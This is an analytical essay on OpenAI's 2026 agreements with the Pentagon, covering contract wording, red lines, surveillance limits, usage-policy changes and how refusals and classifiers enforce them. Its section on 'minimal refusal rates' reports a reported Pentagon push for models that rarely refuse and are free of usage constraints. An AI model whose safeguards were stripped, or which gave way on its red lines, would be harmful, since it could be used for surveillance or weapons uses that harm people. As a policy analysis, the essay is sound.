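The agreement of 27 February 2026, which put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks, grew out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had been the only large commercial AI maker with models approved for use at the Pentagon, through a partnership with the data company Palantir. That overlooks Azure OpenAI, which had been cleared for classified work since 2025, although Microsoft sold it. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on ruling out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January the defence secretary, Pete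 Hegseth, publicly criticised AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

The talks collapsed on 27 February. President Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar military contractors from doing business with it. Late that night Altman announced an agreement with the Pentagon and said it had accepted OpenAI's limits. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) described those limits as similar to Anthropic's.

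It is not clear why OpenAI could sign a deal with the Pentagon and Anthropic could not. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic "was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, a person familiar with the talks said that the Pentagon had adopted some of Anthropic's wording that week, but Anthropic thought the department could still set the restrictions aside when it deemed that necessary. If both accounts are right, the companies differed over how far they trusted the wording.

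The timing made OpenAI look as if it had profited from a rival's punishment. Altman admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed" and looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had wanted to calm the dispute, had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI developer the same terms, and had told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic. On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced additional wording on domestic surveillance. A federal judge ruled in late August that the designation was unlawful.

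OpenAI also wrote that it had held back from classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready. That may be true of its own deployments, but its models were already available for classified work through Microsoft. The February agreement added a direct relationship, in which OpenAI runs its own safeguards and sends its own staff.

The January 2024 deletion was at most a distant cause of this agreement. OpenAI could hardly have signed it with the ban in place, but the opportunity on 27 February came from the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Other companies soon had the same opportunity, and DW reported that in May the Pentagon signed classified-network agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

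There is little public evidence of what the Pentagon has done with OpenAI's models on those networks. A contract amendment dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and allows their deployment to "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations. The amendment doesn't show that any such postings have taken place.

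The American war on Iran began the day after the agreement. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that US forces selected targets with Maven, a Palantir system whose language model was Anthropic's Claude. Poulson also found that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract to provide "AI platform training" to Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, which attacked Iranian communications at the start of the war. The $3.5 million was more than the Pentagon had committed under the "$200 million" contract. But it paid for training, and the contract's description doesn't indicate that Cyber Command used OpenAI's models in the attacks.

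## The limits on military use that replaced the ban

The 2023 ban was a single public rule that applied to every customer. OpenAI now limits military use mainly through contracts that are only partly public, technical safeguards it runs itself, and case-by-case approvals. An early example was the February 2026 deal to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, in which OpenAI agreed to the Pentagon's request to allow "all lawful uses" of the chatbot.

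Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI had deliberated for months over whether its employees would accept the deal. Under one term of the deal, OpenAI could not forbid a lawful use because it found the use immoral or thought the model too unreliable for it. But OpenAI planned to supply the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its usual guardrails, so the model could still refuse some requests. Google and xAI had accepted the same term and, according to Albergotti, had also removed some of their models' restrictions.

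The term "any lawful use" was Pentagon policy. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) traces it to a January 2026 memo in which Hegseth gave the department 180 days to add that language to its contracts for AI services. The memo also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, thinks these constraints could include a model's refusals as well as a company's written rules.

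The way the Pentagon buys AI means that a contract can override a company's public usage policy. As Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), an agency that buys ordinary commercial software starts from the seller's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy. But the Pentagon made its 2025 deals with OpenAI and three rivals as "other transactions", flexible agreements for research and prototypes that are exempt from the main procurement rules. The two sides negotiate the terms of these agreements, which could therefore differ from OpenAI's public policy. At the time, that policy banned developing, buying or using weapons, all of which the Pentagon does lawfully.

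### The red lines and the contract wording

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The next day, it published three red lines and an extract from the contract. The extract begins by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. It then sets limits that are narrower than the red lines.

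| OpenAI's red line | Contract wording published on 28 February |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" the laws and orders it lists |
| No directing autonomous weapons | No independently directing them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over high-stakes decisions that need human approval under the same authorities |

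The red line on autonomous weapons has no exceptions, whereas the contract clause applies only where some other rule requires human control. The extract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, dated 25 January 2023. The Decoder pointed out that this directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. If a weapon met that standard without human control, the clause might not stop OpenAI's model from directing it.

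Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, argued that the published wording requires the Pentagon only to obey the law and its own policies, and that it can change those policies whenever it wants. Amending a directive is a formal step that outsiders might notice, but OpenAI has no say in it.

OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) that the published wording doesn't achieve this. The sentence about the directive only describes what the directive requires, and the extract has no "freezing clause", the usual way to tie a contract to the law on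 a given date.

They also rely on Supreme Court cases. In one from 1911, a couple lost the lifetime passes a railway had promised them, because Congress had since banned free travel. That case is of limited help because it concerned a later law that forbade what a contract had promised. The worry about OpenAI's contract is that a later law or policy might permit more, and the Pentagon could promise to keep to a stricter standard without limiting what Congress may enact. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) is a closer precedent. They say the Court read a duty to comply with applicable regulations as covering future ones.

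The argument from the contract's wording is the stronger one. Tillipman thinks the contract's mention of the directive's date gives OpenAI's reading limited support, but that whether that reading is right depends on language the company has not published.

### The surveillance amendment

The original surveillance clause depended on existing law, which leaves a large gap. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that US agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers, and that using AI to analyse enough of it could amount to mass surveillance. When someone on X asked whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to analyse such data at scale, Mulligan replied that it "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* showed that this was wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought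 Americans' location data without a warrant, and its lawyers had approved the practice.

After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on additional wording, which OpenAI published on 2 March. It bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had not yet signed the new language.

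The amendment appears to go further than current law, since it restricts what the Pentagon may do with data it can lawfully buy. But it opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman thinks could either reinforce the ban or make it conditional on the Pentagon's reading of those laws. The word "intentionally" may also exempt information about Americans found incidentally in a broader search. The published text doesn't define "domestic surveillance", so OpenAI and the Pentagon could disagree about whether a broad search counts as surveillance.

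Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the Pentagon might not regard compiling dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance." Carson co-founded a political group that gets some of its money from Anthropic, but the lack of a definition of "surveillance" is a problem regardless of who points it out. The new wording is still better than the old, because the Pentagon would find it harder to defend deliberately tracking Americans just by showing that it had bought the data legally.

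Carson also doubted that the exclusion of intelligence agencies was in the contract, and OpenAI published no contract wording for it. Mulligan told a critic on X that she was not obliged to share contract language and that she would want to work with the National Security Agency "if the right safeguards were in place".

### Enforcing the limits

OpenAI relies on more than the contract. It says that its models run only in the cloud, that its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are involved, and that it fully controls its "safety stack". The safety stack is the set of safeguards around a model, including classifiers that monitor how customers use it. According to OpenAI, this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

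Tillipman considers the safety stack perhaps the most meaningful protection, because it can block a use as it happens. Contract remedies usually come later. OpenAI said it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, but by then the forbidden use would already have happened. If the agreement is an "other transaction", the standard procedure for federal contract disputes doesn't apply unless the parties wrote a similar procedure into the agreement.

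OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons would have to run the model on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only deal excludes. The Decoder objected that a drone could receive targeting decisions from a model on a distant server. An enemy could jam the connection, so a military would have good reason to avoid that design, but the cloud restriction doesn't make it impossible.

It is harder to say what happens when the safety stack blocks something lawful. The contract permits all lawful purposes, but OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safeguards, and the terms that would settle such a conflict are not public, according to Washington Technology. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would want the safeguard changed. At a staff meeting in early March, Altman said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack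 annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. If OpenAI's control depends on having better models, that control could weaken when a more compliant rival catches up.

The unpublished contract may set stricter limits than the published extract. In September 2026 Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines. He described the one on autonomous weapons without the qualification in the published clause. A contract document dated 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department attorney, said in March that OpenAI could clear up the doubts only by releasing the contract.

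### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

When OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" for GenAI.mil, it kept refusals as its safeguard. In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* revealed a document suggesting that the Pentagon wanted to weaken that safeguard too. The document, labelled P00003, was an updated version of OpenAI's prototype contract. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defined as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates".

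The Intercept had sued for final, signed contracts and asked the Pentagon to leave out drafts. The document was not marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no definite date.

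Evans said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft and had agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the wording does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, a slightly narrower denial because it does not cover contracts no longer in force.

OpenAI's account is plausible, since negotiators often strike out a customer's proposals and government offices sometimes release the wrong file. But a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003, though not whether that version contained the clause. The agreement of 27 February has the same heading about testing "Mission Models", but the text beneath it is redacted. The released document is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but only weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to it.

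Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards". That may be too strong, because an ammunition depot would need a model that answers some questions about explosives, and a developer could remove those refusals while leaving others in place. OpenAI said in February that it would not give the Pentagon models with their guardrails off or without safety training. It could keep that promise and still supply a model trained to refuse less often, so readers can't tell from the promise how many military requests the model would refuse.

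### The National Security Principles

OpenAI had announced more general limits on 8 July 2026 in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The company brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help draw up its National Security Principles, and consulted staff from several teams. The principles apply to current and future national security and law enforcement work, including the Pentagon deal.

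The OpenAI principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment and accountability, and uses that evade the law or oversight. They are more specific than the February red lines in some respects. For example, OpenAI will not support using its models to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, to fabricate evidence, or to decide automatically that someone meets the legal standard for arrest.

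However, the principles are looser on weapons than the February red line. They oppose systems that choose and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization". They require people to make informed decisions beforehand about what kind of target the system may engage, where and for how long, but not to approve each action. A drone that picked its own targets within those limits might satisfy the principles, but the red line would forbid OpenAI's technology from directing it.

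OpenAI describes the contract and its general principles as consistent. They can be, because a contract may be stricter than the principles. But a future customer's contract would not necessarily include the February restriction.

The principles also do not rule out targeting or offensive military operations outright. OpenAI argues that the same operation can look offensive or defensive depending on its purpose and context, so it asks whether a use stays within its other limits. Systems that automate much of the targeting process get closer scrutiny, and reviewers should consider whether people can manage them effectively. Under the principles, nominal human involvement is not enough, because the person checking a system's output may defer to it or lack time to check it. This partly addresses Khlaaf's objection to AI that advises on targets, if OpenAI applies the test strictly.

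Outsiders will have trouble judging whether it does. OpenAI compares its approvals to common law, in which individual decisions gradually clarify the rules. Courts normally publish their decisions, but OpenAI commits only to sharing its precedents within the company, as far as law and security allow. It says it will communicate any resulting changes to the principles.

In the principles, OpenAI also accepts that its view of its models may be limited in highly sensitive settings, which is hard to reconcile with its February assurance that it could independently verify compliance. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, says that overseeing the government is a job for elected officials and public institutions. The company offered $5 million in training, technical support and credits to help oversight bodies use and evaluate AI. This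 might help inspectors who already have access to classified work, but it doesn't give them any new powers.

### The usage policy now in force

OpenAI added these arrangements to its public rules in a revision announced on 21 October 2026 and effective from 20 November. The revised policy forbids using its services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". It also bans developing, buying or using weapons, and requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in national security and other sensitive areas.

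Much of this was already in the version effective from 29 October 2025, which survives in a copy hosted by the software company Databricks. That version had the same weapons ban and required OpenAI's approval for "national security or intelligence purposes". The 2026 revision added law enforcement. OpenAI added the approval rule at some point after January 2024, but neither of the two changelog entries for 2025 mentions it. One describes clarifications about applicable law, and the other describes a universal set of policies across OpenAI's products.

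The approval rule partly restores what OpenAI removed in January 2024, because the military purpose of the work matters again even when the task is harmless. Unlike the ban, the rule lets OpenAI give permission. For anyone without permission, the current policy is stricter than the one that replaced the ban.

The larger change in 2026 was an explicit system of exceptions. OpenAI may exempt particular partners from "certain restrictions" after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, and may require written terms. The customer must still comply with OpenAI's requirements on human judgment and its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and evading oversight. The policy does not list which other restrictions OpenAI may waive, or commit the company to publishing the exceptions it grants.

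The revision also requires OpenAI's approval for "model-access intermediaries", meaning services that let third parties use OpenAI's models directly. An application that uses a model only to power its own features doesn't need this approval. Microsoft's Azure service seems to fit the definition of an intermediary, but the rule covers only OpenAI's approval of the service, not of each customer, so it doesn't settle whether an army that buys the models from Microsoft must follow OpenAI's rules or only Microsoft's.

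### The five cases under the current rules

The marks below follow the wording of the November 2026 policy and the July principles. An approved partner is one whose particular use OpenAI has reviewed and accepted.

| Task | Without approval | Approved partner |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising army procurement paperwork | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| Finding flaws in open-source software for DARPA | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
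| Analysing reports for a military intelligence agency | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Ranking targets for an air strike | Forbidden | Possible after closer review |
| Designing a munition | Forbidden | Unclear |

"National security purposes" would naturally cover army business, such as a soldier using a personal account to summarise a tender for boots. But the policy doesn't define the phrase, so that use might fall outside the rule. If the tender is for missiles, the ban on weapons procurement also applies, and the army would need an exception to it.

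Fixing software for DARPA probably needs OpenAI's approval because of the customer and its purpose, whereas a hospital could request the same repair without approval. OpenAI would have little reason to refuse DARPA, since it named cyber defence as a priority when it announced the principles.

The approval rule makes it clearer than it was in January 2024 when a user must ask OpenAI about intelligence reports. The user no longer has to work out how close an analysis comes to causing an injury. But approval for one part of the Pentagon doesn't cover the rest. If the Pentagon's assurance about its intelligence agencies still holds, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose official spoke of looking at ChatGPT in 2023, would need a new agreement.

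For approved partners, the rules have loosened most on ranking targets. Both earlier policies are best read as forbidding it, but the current principles allow OpenAI to support it if people keep real control over the decision to use force. A partner would probably also need an exception to the ban on using weapons.

OpenAI's public policy forbids weapons development, as it did in 2023 and January 2024, but it doesn't rule out an exception. Neither the principles nor the published extract of the Pentagon contract mentions designing weapons. Designing a munition is a lawful purpose for a defence ministry, so the published wording would allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for it. Only unpublished terms or the safety stack could prevent that.
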